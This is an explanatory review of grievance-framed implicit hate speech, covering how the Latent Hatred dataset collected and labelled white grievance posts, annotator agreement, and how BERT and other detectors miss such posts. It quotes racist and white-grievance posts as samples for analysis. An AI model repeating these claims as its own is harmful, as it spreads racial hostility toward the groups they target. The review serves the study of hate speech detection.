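# Grievance-framed implicit hate speech: how datasets label it and how well classifiers and language models detect it

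## What is grievance-framed hate speech?

Grievance-framed hate speech presents the speaker's own group as wronged and another group, or those who favour it, as the wrongdoer. In the form that detection research covers best, the writer claims that white people are the real victims of racism, or that a minority enjoys privileges white people lack. Such posts usually contain no slurs, insults or threats. Detection software can struggle with them because developers built much of it from posts full of obviously abusive words.

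### Explicit and implicit hate

Definitions of hate speech vary between platforms, countries and research groups, but most describe an attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex. Most of the evidence on grievance posts comes from one collection of Twitter posts, which ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues labelled with the help of paid annotators for *Latent Hatred* (2021). The definition they gave the annotators follows Twitter's rules and covers violent threats, repeated slurs and behaviour that incites fear about a protected group.

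Explicit hate attacks a group directly, usually with slurs, insults or open threats. It can also do so without a slur, as in this example from the annotators' instructions: "they all brown people even mexicans hate them all". Implicit hate disparages a group through indirect or coded language, such as sarcasm, metaphor or roundabout phrasing. To illustrate this, ElSherief and colleagues quoted the American political strategist Lee Atwater, who described how appeals to racist voters moved from a repeated slur in 1954 to abstract talk of "forced busing" and "states' rights".

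Other definitions of implicit hate emphasize different features. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, defines it mainly by the absence of overt slurs, profanity and explicitly hateful language. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) adopts an older definition, on which implicit abuse "does not immediately imply or denote abuse", and adds that a reader has to infer the meaning from background knowledge. The second approach is more useful for grievance posts, because most harmless posts also lack slurs. When a grievance post is hateful, it is because of a claim that the reader has to reconstruct.

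People can tell a story of their own group's mistreatment without attacking anyone. In *Automatic hate speech detection*, Baider, Szczepaniak-Kozak and colleagues (2025) studied online comments about Ukrainians under Polish news articles and blogs from 2020 and 2021. They searched for a "self-victimisation" pattern through words such as "victim", "Pole" and "Ukrainian", and found it notable enough to study further. They describe what their software detected, in about 30% of comments on average, as negative sentiment rather than hate speech as such.

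### The parts of a grievance claim

A complete grievance claim has four parts: a group that supposedly suffers, a group or institution to blame, a privilege that the favoured group allegedly enjoys, and an appeal to fairness or equal rights. Many posts leave one or two of these for the reader to infer. The white grievance label in *Latent Hatred* covers frustration over a minority's perceived privilege and posts that portray the majority as the real victims of racism. Its definition therefore specifies the sufferer and the privilege, but not who is to blame or the appeal to fairness.

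Grievance-framed hate speech can blame a minority or whoever acts on its behalf. *Aggrieved Whiteness*, an essay on white identity politics, describes an outlook that treats government programmes and social movements against racial inequality as injustices to white people. *A new variation of modern prejudice* summarises the beliefs that psychologists have called "symbolic racism" since the 1970s: racism is no longer widespread, Black people are responsible for their own lower status, they enjoy privileges they do not deserve, and they keep demanding special treatment. A person who holds the first two beliefs will naturally see any remedy for inequality as a favour.

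The appeal to fairness makes the claim respectable, and there is some experimental evidence that it wins support from people outside the aggrieved group. PsyPost's *a new psychological concept called digressive victimhood* reports research by Danbold and colleagues on two ways that members of dominant groups respond to accusations of discrimination. They either claim to suffer discrimination too (the competitive reply) or change the subject to some other harm, such as a threat to free speech (the digressive reply). Both White and non-White participants preferred the digressive reply, and in both groups support for it was associated with seeing it as a universal principle that protects everyone.

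ElSherief and colleagues illustrate white grievance with the post "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist". The post adds a second claim, that white lives don't matter, to a well-known slogan and suggests that holding both views would be racist, which is true. Someone reading it literally would see an objection to racism, and a tip on the annotators' screen told them not to count pointing out racism as hate speech.

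The post implies something like "Black activists are racist towards white people", but inferring this takes several more steps. The slogan "Black lives matter" contains no claim about white lives. The post's author added that clause, which changes the meaning to "only Black lives matter". On that reading, the people who chant the slogan rank lives by race, which makes them the racists and white people their victims. The public concern for Black deaths that they seek becomes a privilege that white people do not receive. In the last two words, the author appeals to fairness by using anti-racists' own standard against them.

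To see any of this, a reader must know that Black Lives Matter is a movement against police brutality towards Black people and that its supporters mean "matter too". The reader must also recognise that the question is rhetorical, and it helps to know the retort that anti-racists are the real racists. Someone who had never heard of the movement might take the post for a slightly odd but decent remark.

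Even with this context, a reader may hesitate to call the post hate speech. It explicitly disparages a political movement, and race, the protected characteristic, enters only if the reader infers that the attack extends to the people the movement speaks for. Someone who had sincerely misunderstood the slogan could have typed the same nine words. ElSherief and colleagues justify the category partly by citing work that links this kind of language to extremist behaviour and support for violence. That link is a reason to care about the category as a whole, but it is less help in judging a single post. Telling hostile grievance from sincere complaint is a separate and difficult problem.

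In another of their grievance examples, a human annotator and a model disagreed about who was being attacked. The post reads "soon white people will not be a majority anywhere. you believe". The annotator named minorities as the target and wrote the implication as "minorities want to take over the world". GPT-2, an early language model that the team had trained to write such statements, named whites as the target and produced "whites have been driven out of the country". ElSherief and colleagues count the two answers as complementary and therefore aligned. This seems generous, because the model's output repeats the grievance but leaves out the accusation against minorities, which is the part that could make the post hateful.

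An explicit attack doesn't need this kind of interpretation. In one example from the annotators' instructions, the writer threatens to tear the target's limbs apart and ends with the n-word. A reader needs to know only what the slur means, since the example doesn't tell a victim story, mention privilege or appeal to fairness.

A specific complaint of discrimination looks much more like the grievance post. An invented example is "My manager told me in March that she would not promote a white man, and I kept the email." Like the post, it has a sufferer, a culprit and an implied standard of equal treatment. But it concerns one decision by one person, someone could check it, and it makes no claim about what a minority is like or wants. It may also support a legal claim. Level Man's *Why White Men Claim They're the Real Victims of Discrimination*, an opinion piece hostile to such claims, quotes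 a post in which the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told white men who had experienced discrimination at work that they might be able to recover money under federal civil rights law.

American survey figures suggest that more white people believe their group faces discrimination than say they have experienced it themselves. According to *Race and other sociodemographic categories are differentially linked to multiple dimensions*, 55% of white respondents in a 2017 national survey believed that discrimination against white people exists. In a 2016 Pew poll, 30% of white respondents said they had encountered racial discrimination, and only 2% said they experienced it regularly. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap is not exact. Because about half of white respondents held the belief about their group, expressing it is not enough on its own to mark a post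 as extremist.

### Victim claims among white separatists and anti-immigrant forum users

The white grievance category rests on two sociological studies that ElSherief and colleagues cite. The earlier is Mitch Berbrier's 2000 article on the victim ideology of white supremacists and white separatists in the United States. Berbrier examined dozens of these groups' media appearances and publications and found a carefully crafted pattern of victim claims, according to a summary from The Atlantic that appears in Commentary's *the alt rights victimhood pimps identity politics*. According to the same summary, the groups used victimhood to assure themselves that they were not racist, since they were suffering too.

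Level Man quotes the five connected themes that Berbrier identified: that white people are victims of discrimination, that others are taking away their rights, that they face stigma if they express racial pride, that they lose self-esteem as a result, and that the end product is the elimination of "the white race". Scientia's *Ideology, White Supremacy, and Violence in America*, a profile of the criminologist Deena Isom, sets out matching themes and adds some detail. For instance, it describes the discrimination as the "reverse" kind that supremacists see in employment policies favouring marginalised groups.

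These themes range from a complaint that many people outside the movement would share to a fantasy of extinction. The nine-word post about Black Lives Matter is at the mild end, while the post about white people no longer being a majority anywhere is close to the last theme. Berbrier's material came from organised activists and documents their public claims. It cannot show that a stranger who voices the first theme also believes the fifth.

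Katrina Rebecca Bloch, Tiffany Taylor and Karen Martinez, in *Playing the race card* (2020), studied threads about illegal immigration on nativist extremist forums rather than activists' publications. They found three uses of the phrase "race card". First, participants appealed to abstract liberalism, meaning general principles such as equal opportunity, to argue that immigrants use the race card to gain resources they do not deserve. Second, they denied that immigration had anything to do with race. Both arguments depend on a colour-blind stance, the view that race should play no part in the discussion. Third, participants told what the sociologists call a White injury narrative, with themselves as the victims and immigrants as the villains. The sociologists point out the paradox of stressing race in this way while arguing for colour-blindness.

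Their wider conclusion, that this rhetoric represents a transition in the rise of ethnonationalist populism across Western democracies, is a strong claim to base on forum threads. The narrower finding matters for detection because participants who tell the injury narrative may name white people and immigrants outright, while those who keep to the colour-blind version can make much the same accusation without mentioning race. Naming these groups gives software a surface cue, a word or pattern it can use without working out what the post claims.

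### How a detector reaches a label

A trained classifier learns from posts that people have labelled. ElSherief and colleagues used 60% of their labelled posts for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test. Their simplest models, linear support vector machines, turn a post into numerical features such as word counts, multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results; the total decides the label. They also trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT converts the post into a long list of numbers that reflect each word's context, and a final layer uses that list to score each label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that its scores match the human labels more closely. BERT never receives a definition of hate speech, so it can use any pattern that distinguishes posts with different labels, including the mere presence of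 a group's name.

A prompted language model labels a post by following written instructions, which may include a definition of hate speech or a few examples, while its weights stay fixed. The wording of those instructions therefore matters a good deal. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested definitions assembled from interchangeable pieces. One piece includes implicit hate speech and mentions irony, stereotypes and misinformation, but does not list grievance. Another exempts attacks on a person's ideas or opinions, even offensive ones. A model that applied this exemption strictly could treat the Black Lives Matter post as criticism of a movement and label it as not hateful.

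Language models can also give conflicting answers about whether a post has an implied meaning. *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on training language models to label posts and explain the labels, includes several model answers for one *Latent Hatred* post about people who "aren't buying the lie" of diversity. One answer labels the post as not hate, on the grounds that it contains no discriminatory language towards any specific group. Another interprets the wording as coded disparagement of people of colour and labels the post as implicit hate, which is also the dataset's label.

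### How researchers score detectors

Suppose that a test set holds 100 posts with the label hateful and 200 with the label not hateful, and that a detector produces these results:

| Human label | Detector marks hate | Detector marks not hate |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (100) | 70 | 30 |
| Not hateful (200) | 20 | 180 |

Precision is the share of the detector's hate verdicts that match the human label, here 70 out of 90, or 77.8%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that it catches, 70 out of 100, or 70%. The miss rate is the remainder, 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that it wrongly marks as hate, 20 out of 200, or 10%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure:

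F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This calculation gives 73.7% for the hateful class and 87.8% for the not-hateful class. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 80.7%.

None of these numbers is enough on its own to judge a detector. A detector that marked every post as hate would have a miss rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%. The miss rate is also calculated as if the human labels were correct, so a "missed" grievance post is one that the detector labeled differently from the annotators, who may have disagreed with one another.

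An overall score can also hide poor performance on one kind of hate. If 25 of the 100 hateful posts above were grievance posts and the detector missed 15 of them, its miss rate would be 60% on grievance and 20% on everything else, but every figure in the table would stay the same. When a detector decides only between hate and not hate, researchers can compare its miss rates on grievance and other kinds of hate, but not its false-positive rates, because a harmless post wrongly marked as hate belongs to no category of hate.

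## How does the Latent Hatred dataset define and label white grievance?

White grievance is the largest of the dataset's six implicit hate categories, with 1,538 of 6,346 posts. To build the dataset, ElSherief and colleagues collected posts linked to American hate groups, filtered out the obvious abuse, paid crowd workers to separate hate from everything else, and trained three research assistants to sort the implicit hate into categories. Each step affected which grievance posts the dataset includes and how far users can trust their labels.

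### Collecting and filtering the posts

ElSherief and colleagues started with the eight largest ideological clusters in the 2019 list of US hate groups from the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation that tracks extremism. The clusters were Black separatist, white nationalist, anti-Muslim, anti-LGBT, neo-Nazi, racist skinhead, Ku Klux Klan and anti-immigrant. The researchers matched groups to Twitter accounts by name and profile text and kept the three accounts with the most followers in each cluster. They then collected all 4,748,226 tweets, retweets and replies from those accounts' timelines between January 2015 and December 2017.

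Spread over 24 accounts, that total is about 180 posts per account per day for three years, so it probably includes many posts by other people. The paper describes its source as hate groups "and their followers". Some of the writers were opponents. One post in the public data suggests killing "vile nazis like you", and the words most typical of the Klan cluster include "#opkkk" and "#hoodsoff", which come from a campaign by the hacker group Anonymous to unmask Klan members. Readers therefore cannot assume that a hate group wrote any given post, which matters when the wording alone is ambiguous.

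ElSherief and colleagues next selected tweets by keyword. For every noun, adjective and hashtag, they calculated a log odds ratio, which measures how much more typical a word is of one ideology's posts than of others. A statistical correction kept very rare words from dominating the results. They took the top 25 words for each ideology and kept only tweets that contained at least one of them. For white nationalists, the most typical adjectives included "white", "anti-white" and "racial". This step was therefore especially likely to keep posts that complain of "anti-white" treatment, but it could exclude grievance posts in blander language.

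The last filter removed open abuse. The team used HateSonar, an existing classifier, to sort posts into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and deleted those it labeled offensive. They then searched the remaining posts, including those labeled hate speech, and deleted any that contained a word from either of two online lists of swear words and slurs.

This explains why explicit hate is so rare in the dataset. Crowd workers later found only 933 explicit posts, about 5% of those they labelled. These posts are also unusual, because they had to strike readers as openly hateful without using a listed slur. ElSherief and colleagues found expletives in 3.2% of the hateful posts in their dataset, compared with about 70% or more in two earlier Twitter datasets that other teams built from lists of hateful or offensive terms. A detector's score on explicit hate here is therefore weak evidence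 of how well it handles ordinary slurs.

The filter also limits what the dataset can show about grievance, because it removed posts that combined a claim of victimhood with a listed slur before annotators saw them. The white grievance category therefore contains mostly posts without overt slurs. Some newly coined slurs passed the filter. One white grievance post about an attack on a protester in Ferguson, Missouri, contains the word "negrogeddon", which was apparently on neither list.

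### The six categories

ElSherief and colleagues drew their categories from social science and earlier work on hate speech detection:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| White grievance | Frustration over a minority group's perceived privilege; casting majority groups as the real victims of racism |
| Incitement to violence | Flaunting in-group unity and power; elevating known hate groups and ideologies |
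| Inferiority language | Implying that a group or person is inferior, including comparisons with animals, insects or disease |
| Irony | Using sarcasm, humour or satire to attack or demean a protected group or person |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Associating a protected group with crime, terrorism or other negative attributes; Holocaust denial and similar falsehoods |
| Threatening and intimidation | Conveying a commitment to a target's pain, loss or violation of rights, including indirect threats |

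The name "white grievance" mentions only white people, but the category's definition refers to "majority groups". Annotators followed the definition at least once, when they applied the label to a post in the public data that accuses India's Congress party of bringing in Rohingya and Bangladeshi migrants to destroy Hindus. The post doesn't mention white people, but Hindus are the majority in India. Both the name and the definition exclude victim claims by minorities, even though Black separatist groups form the largest SPLC cluster, at 27.1%. Whether a category should apply only to majorities is a separate dispute.

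The six categories overlap, as ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge. Irony describes how a post is worded, and the other five describe what it claims or does, so a sarcastic grievance post fits two categories. Their example of irony is "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", which they interpret as an attack on Disney for supposedly hiring only non-citizens or non-whites. This complaint about a favoured minority would fit equally well under white grievance. The public file has a column for a second category, but it is empty for all the posts discussed below, so the dataset contains more grievance-framed posts than the number labelled white grievance.

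### Crowd labels and expert labels

In the first stage, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, marked each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. To qualify, they had to score at least 90% on a five-question test, which meant getting every question right. They saw only the text of the tweet, without its author or the conversation around it. Three workers labelled each tweet. At least two agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%.

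The majority votes produced 933 explicit, 4,909 implicit and 13,291 not-hate labels. (These add up to 19,133, slightly more than the paper's stated total of 19,112.) Only the implicit posts went on to the second stage, so if the crowd judged a grievance post harmless, it kept the not-hate label and no expert reviewed it. That may have happened fairly often, because many grievance posts sound like objections to racism, which the tip on the workers' screen exempted. A detector that marks such a post as hate would be scored as making a false positive.

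ElSherief and colleagues first had crowd workers label the six categories too, in three batches of around 200 tweets, but got less than 30% agreement. They then hired three research assistants, whom the paper calls experts, and trained them on seven small pilot batches, resolving disagreements after each one. The three then labeled 150 tweets independently and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61. A second check on 150 tweets, halfway through the labeling, gave 0.55.

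Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that give a post the same label. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would match if everyone picked labels at random, in proportion to how often each label occurs overall. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

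The annotators had eight options: the six categories, "other" and "not hate". If the test batches had the same mix of labels as all 4,909 posts, two annotators would agree by chance on about 22% of posts. A kappa of 0.61 then means that they chose the same label for about 69% of posts, and 0.55 means about 65%.

Annotators agreed more on white grievance than on most categories. Its kappa was 0.61 at the first check and 0.63 at the second, while irony's fell from 0.40 to 0.31. Under the same assumption about the mix of labels, when one annotator chose white grievance, a second would also have chosen it about three times in four, compared with about one in three for irony. The kappa for threatening fell from 1.00 to 0.66, but threats were so rare that a batch of 150 probably contained only one or two.

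These figures are about normal for the task. In *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025), five annotators with a background in linguistics decided whether each of 798 tweets abused an identity group, abused someone else or was not abusive. Their kappa was 0.54, which is "moderate" agreement on a widely used scale. Parent and colleagues note that the scale was designed for two annotators and two classes, so it may not suit more complicated tasks. Labels also depend heavily on the annotation guidelines. In this study, the guidelines did not count criticism of double standards about discrimination as abusive, and many grievance posts take that form.

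Parent and colleagues published all five annotations for every tweet, so users can see which tweets divided the annotators. Users can't see this for the type of hate assigned to most *Latent Hatred* posts, because after the first test the three research assistants each labelled a separate part of the data. ElSherief and colleagues say they did this because of their budget; the two stages together cost $15,000. A typical white grievance post therefore has three crowd votes on whether it is hateful, at least two of them for implicit hate, and one person's label for the type of hate.

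That one research assistant could also overrule the crowd by marking a post as not hate. The team removed these posts, about 15% of the 4,909 that the crowd had labeled implicit hate, which left 4,153.

### Adding posts to the small categories

White grievance, incitement and stereotypes made up 88% of the 4,153 posts, while only 57 posts were threats. Because a classifier learns little from so few examples, ElSherief and colleagues searched for more posts in the inferiority, irony and threat categories.

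They trained a BERT classifier on the existing labels and ran it on 364,300 unlabelled tweets from their own collection. From its predictions they randomly drew 1,800 tweets for each of the three small categories. They also took posts from two existing datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus and Social Bias Frames. The research assistants labelled the new material, and 2,193 posts joined the implicit hate set:

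| Category | Before | After | Added posts as share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | 1,455 | 1,538 | 5% |
| Incitement | 1,176 | 1,269 | 7% |
| Stereotypes | 1,032 | 1,133 | 9% |
| Inferiority | 241 | 863 | 72% |
| Irony | 134 | 797 | 83% |
| Threatening | 57 | 666 | 91% |
| Other | 58 | 80 | 28% |

The team was not looking for grievance posts, so the 83 new ones presumably came from the candidates for other categories or from the outside material.

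After the expansion, the categories differ in how their posts were collected. Nearly all the white grievance posts come from the original keyword search, while nine in ten threats come from a classifier's suggestions or from other datasets. ElSherief and colleagues warn that posts selected by a classifier may be easier to classify, and that posts from other datasets contain quirks that a model can exploit. If a detector misses more grievance posts than threats, some of the difference may come from how the posts were collected rather than from grievance itself.

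### What the labelled posts look like

Twenty posts labeled white grievance in the public data give a rough idea of what the label covers. Nineteen contain some form of the word "white", including six with "anti-white" or a close variant, as expected given the keywords. About thirteen of the twenty fit the definition fairly plainly, and the rest are harder to place. Twenty posts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show what kinds of errors to expect.

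One clear case is "they say they are anti-racist but what they really are is anti-white!" It casts white people as the real victims of racism and anti-racists as the culprits, which repeats the second half of the definition almost word for word. Another accuses UK Sport, which funds British Olympic athletes, of "anti white racism" for cutting money for "white sports" before the Tokyo games. The privilege is implied here, since the money presumably goes to other groups' sports. A third asks where the media outrage is after a "racist black gang" supposedly lynched and robbed a white man, which implies that the press would have cared more about a Black victim.

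All three posts clearly belong in this category if they are hate speech, but whether they are hate speech is less certain. The post about the gang may describe a real, racially motivated attack, and it is hateful only if the reader takes the attackers to represent Black people in general. The UK Sport post criticises a funding decision that someone could look up.

The three doubtful cases each have a different problem. One reads, in full, "are forever white racemass murderers!!!" The subject is missing, perhaps because the data omit user names. If "white race mass murderers" means people who murder the white race, this is a grievance post, but if it means murderers who are white, the post attacks white people and the label is wrong. The second, "I think white people are waking up in unprecedented numbers", doesn't mention a victim or privilege. It sounds more like the display of group unity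 described in the definition of incitement. The third claims that "leftism" has meant "enabling #islamists" since before the Crusades. It is hostile to the left and perhaps to Muslims, but it isn't about racism or a wronged majority.

Similar posts also received different labels. A tweet claiming that the "jewish harvard professor noel ignatiev wants to abolish the white race" is labeled white grievance, while a nearly identical one without the professor's name is labeled a stereotype. Either label makes sense, because the claim casts white people as victims and a Jewish academic as the villain, but the annotators had to choose one. A headline that white Britons will be a minority by 2066 is labeled white grievance, while a headline that white faces will soon be a minority in New Zealand is labeled incitement, which is harder to defend.

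These inconsistencies affect any figure for a single category, because whether a post counts as grievance depends partly on who labelled it. They don't affect whether a post is classed as hate, since both posts in each pair count as implicit hate.

### Attempts to check the labels

No published study appears to have relabelled the white grievance posts as a group. The closest is an appendix to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, where Brook and Markov (2025) discuss doubtful labels they found while analysing their classifier's errors. They report that many tweets with general references to race and whiteness are labelled white grievance when another category might suit them better, but they don't give a count. Their one example is a tweet urging "#aryan men & women" to rise up or see the white race disappear, which they would call incitement.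 That tweet is already labelled incitement in the public data, so it doesn't support their point. But the post about white people "waking up" is the kind of case they describe.

Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) relabelled part of the data in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*. They took posts that *Latent Hatred* labels as implicit, discarded the few that didn't meet their own definition of hate speech, and had annotators label the rest as explicit or implicit. The annotators labelled 317 of the remaining 617 posts explicit and 300 implicit. Agreement on this question had been high in their pilot, with a two-annotator kappa of 0.79.

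This result shows that much of the dataset's "implicit" hate is fairly direct, but it does not mean that half the original labels were mistakes, because the two papers define explicit hate differently. Ocampo and colleagues count a post as explicit when the dictionary meaning of its words is hateful, so "Negros are so dumb", their example from another dataset, is explicit. ElSherief and colleagues tied explicit hate more closely to particular keywords, which they had mostly filtered out beforehand. It isn't clear how far the result applies to white grievance, because the published totals do not separate the six categories.

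Both studies accept that most of the posts are hateful. *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) tested that assumption on a random sample of 795 implicit hate posts. The researchers asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT whether each post was implicitly hateful, and it did not confirm the dataset's label for 159 of them. They then showed those 159 posts to new crowd workers, three per post, and scored each answer as +1 for hateful, −1 for not hateful and 0 for unsure.

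The workers who saw only the posts leaned towards rating them not hateful, with an average of −0.41. Other workers also saw the dataset's implied statement, a short note by an earlier annotator on what the post suggests about its target, and their average was +0.29. One post asks whether identitarianism, a far-right ideology, has a better future than the "alt right" label. Its implied statement is "non-white people are enemies". The post doesn't say this, and a reader would have to know a good deal about the movement to infer it.

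The change may have occurred because the statements gave workers background they needed to understand the posts, or because they told workers what to conclude. The people who wrote the statements had been told that each tweet was implicit hate speech and asked what it implied, so they could not answer that it implied nothing hateful. Huang and colleagues did not show workers the other 636 posts or report results by category, so their experiment gives no error rate, either overall or for grievance.

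Researchers still treat the labels as correct answers. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using language models to annotate text, uses the research assistants' six categories as ground truth and excludes the posts marked "other".

### Datasets without a grievance label

Few datasets separate implicit from explicit hate. *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection* (2023) searched a large catalogue of hate speech datasets for labels containing the word "implicit" and found four results. The nearest comparisons are the two datasets that ElSherief and colleagues took posts from, and neither has a category for grievance.

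*Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, 2022) presents 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. At least three annotators labelled each post for whether it was an assault on human dignity or a call for violence, which group it targeted, and whether the hate was explicit or implicit. The posts are a random sample, so they represent ordinary traffic on the site better than a keyword search would. But a grievance post that annotators judged hateful would most likely be labelled an implicit assault on human dignity, the same as every other indirect insult.

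*Social Bias Frames* (2019) does not label posts as explicit or implicit. Its annotators recorded how offensive a post was, whether it was lewd, which group it targeted, what it implied about that group, and whether the writer seemed to belong to the group. The implied statements in *Latent Hatred* are modeled on the free-text implications. An annotator could write that a post presents Black people as unfairly privileged, but no label marks such posts, so a researcher would have to read through the answers to find them. The posts in *Social Bias Frames* also differ in kind from those in *Latent Hatred*. According to ElSherief and colleagues, 31% of the posts in *Social Bias Frames* are questions that lead up to a mean joke.

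## How often do trained classifiers miss grievance posts?

The best classifier in the original *Latent Hatred* experiments missed 29.6% of white grievance posts, the second-highest miss rate among the six implicit hate categories. This figure is a reasonable estimate of how a 2021 classifier performed under favourable conditions. The ranking is less reliable because most posts in the three categories with the lowest miss rates were collected in a later round.

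### The 2021 baselines

ElSherief and colleagues compared how well several detectors separate implicit hate from non-hateful posts. Two were ready-made: HateSonar, which the team had already used to filter the posts, and Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for abuse. Both had been trained on explicit hate, but not on the new dataset. The others, linear support vector machines (SVMs) and BERT, were trained on part of the dataset. For one version of BERT, the team added paraphrases to the training set by machine-translating posts into Russian and back.

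| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 43.8 | 48.6 | 39.9 | 54.6 |
| Perspective API | 55.2 | 61.3 | 50.1 | 63.7 |
| Best SVM | 64.4 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| BERT | 68.9 | 66.0 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| Augmented BERT | 70.4 | 73.2 | 67.8 | 77.5 |

The paper describes its precision scores as "macro", but the columns are consistent with each other only if they are scores for the hateful class and about 36% of the test posts are hateful. If so, marking every post as hateful would give an F1 of about 53. HateSonar scored lower than this and Perspective API only slightly higher, so neither was much use on implicit hate. HateSonar scored low partly because the team had already deleted every post that HateSonar labelled offensive.

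The two BERT models have similar F1 scores but make different errors. Plain BERT missed 34.0% of the hateful posts, and augmented BERT missed 26.8%. Their calculated false-positive rates were about 15% and about 20%, respectively. ElSherief and colleagues give miss rates by category only for the augmented model. Plain BERT probably missed more grievance posts, since it labeled fewer posts hateful overall.

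### Miss rates by category

The miss rates below are the published figures for augmented BERT. The post counts are estimates that assume each category makes up the same share of the 20% test split as of the whole dataset. The last column gives the share of each category's posts that the team added when it enlarged the dataset.

| Category | Miss rate | Test posts (estimate) | Missed posts (estimate) | Added posts |
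|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | 36.3% | 254 | 92 | 7% |
| White grievance | 29.6% | 308 | 91 | 5% |
| Stereotypes | 23.3% | 227 | 53 | 9% |
| Inferiority | 12.3% | 173 | 21 | 72% |
| Irony | 9.3% | 159 | 15 | 83% |
| Threatening | 5.5% | 133 | 7 | 91% |

On these estimates, BERT missed about 91 of 308 grievance posts. Grievance and incitement together account for roughly two thirds of all misses. With 308 posts, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true miss rate for grievance could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 35%. The gaps of six or seven points between grievance and both incitement and stereotypes are small enough to be chance, but the gap between these three categories and the other three is much too large for that.

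The estimates add up to 279 missed posts out of 1,254, or 22%, which is lower than the overall miss rate of 26.8%. This may be because the two-way test included posts without a category. *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection* counts 7,100 implicit posts in the dataset, 754 more than ElSherief and colleagues list by category. The difference is close to the 756 posts that crowd workers labeled implicit hate and a research assistant then rejected. If those posts stayed in the test as hateful, it counted a miss whenever BERT classified one as not hateful, even though a research assistant had also rejected the hate label. This would raise the overall miss rate but leave the grievance rate unchanged.

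BERT did comparatively well on grievance in a second task, sorting posts already known to be implicit hate into the six categories. Its F1 for grievance was 66.6, behind only threats at 69.8, while its macro F1 across all six categories was 58.6. One reason is that grievance had the most training examples, about 920. Another is probably that complaints about the treatment of white people have a distinctive topic, which distinguishes them from threats or Holocaust denial. Even an SVM reached 61.4 on grievance by weighting individual words. Topic is much less helpful in the two-way task, where BERT had to distinguish grievance posts from harmless posts about the same topic.

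### How the added posts affect the ranking

ElSherief and colleagues added posts to three categories, and those three have the lowest miss rates. Among them, the miss rate falls as the share of added posts rises. This fits the team's warning that a model might find the added posts easier.

The posts taken from other datasets may be a bigger problem than that warning suggests. The FiADD study, *Focal Inferential Infusion*, lists 13,291 non-hateful posts, exactly the number the crowd workers had produced before the expansion. The team therefore seems to have added only hateful posts, at least in that version of the data. A model could then label a Gab post or a joke from *Social Bias Frames* correctly by recognising its style, without understanding it.

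As a rough calculation, if BERT missed 30% of the original inferiority, irony and threat posts, the same rate as for grievance posts, it would have had to miss about 5% of the added inferiority posts, 5% of the added irony posts and 3% of the added threats to produce the published rates. These three rates are similar, so the whole gap could exist because the added posts were easy.

That does not prove that it did, because some kinds of implicit hate may really be easier to detect. For example, the paper's sample threat, "All immigration of non-whites should be ended", states the harm that the writer wants, whereas a grievance post often leaves the reader to infer its accusation. Scoring the original and added posts separately would help test this, but ElSherief and colleagues don't report those scores. For threats, even separate scores would be inconclusive, because only about 11 of the 57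 original posts would be in the test set.

The expansion therefore weakens the claim that grievance is harder for BERT to detect than irony, inferiority or threats. It has little effect on the 29.6% figure, because 95% of the grievance posts come from the original collection. Grievance can also still be compared with incitement and stereotypes, since those categories contain few added posts. BERT missed about 30% of posts across these three categories, so grievance was about average among posts collected in the same way.

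The 30% rate is probably also optimistic for a detector in ordinary use. BERT's training posts came from the same accounts, years and keywords as the test posts. It was also trained on thousands of examples of implicit hate, which many detectors are not.

### Is explicit hate easier to detect?

*Latent Hatred* is poorly suited to testing whether classifiers miss grievance posts more often than explicit hate, because ElSherief and colleagues removed most posts with slurs before annotation and left explicit hate out of their two-way experiment. Two other studies trained classifiers on both explicit and implicit hate, but neither has a grievance label.

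Ocampo and colleagues combined 29,116 posts from seven datasets and trained models to choose between explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. They used 70% of the posts for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. The training set contained 7,007 explicit posts but only 866 implicit ones, and the test set contained 1,501 explicit posts and 186 implicit ones. About a quarter of the implicit posts came from *Latent Hatred*.

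*I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) introduced AbuseEval, a dataset of about 14,000 tweets relabelled from an existing collection of offensive language. It uses the same three-way division but covers abuse in general, including insults to individuals over their opinions or appearance. A post is explicit if it has a visible sign of abuse, such as profanity or a clearly negative noun, and implicit if the reader has to infer the abuse. The implicit class therefore includes posts that don't express racial grievance, such as one telling someone in England that their views on gun control "stopped mattering in 1776". The test set contained 106 explicit and 72 implicit posts.

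The table gives each model's recall on the two kinds of post:

| Study and model | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Ocampo and colleagues, BERT | 83.3% | 37.1% |
| Ocampo and colleagues, HateBERT | 84.9% | 38.2% |
| Ocampo and colleagues, DeBERTa | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| Ocampo and colleagues, HateBERT with extra data | 82.7% | 55.9% |
| Caselli and colleagues, BERT | 50.9% | 9.8% |

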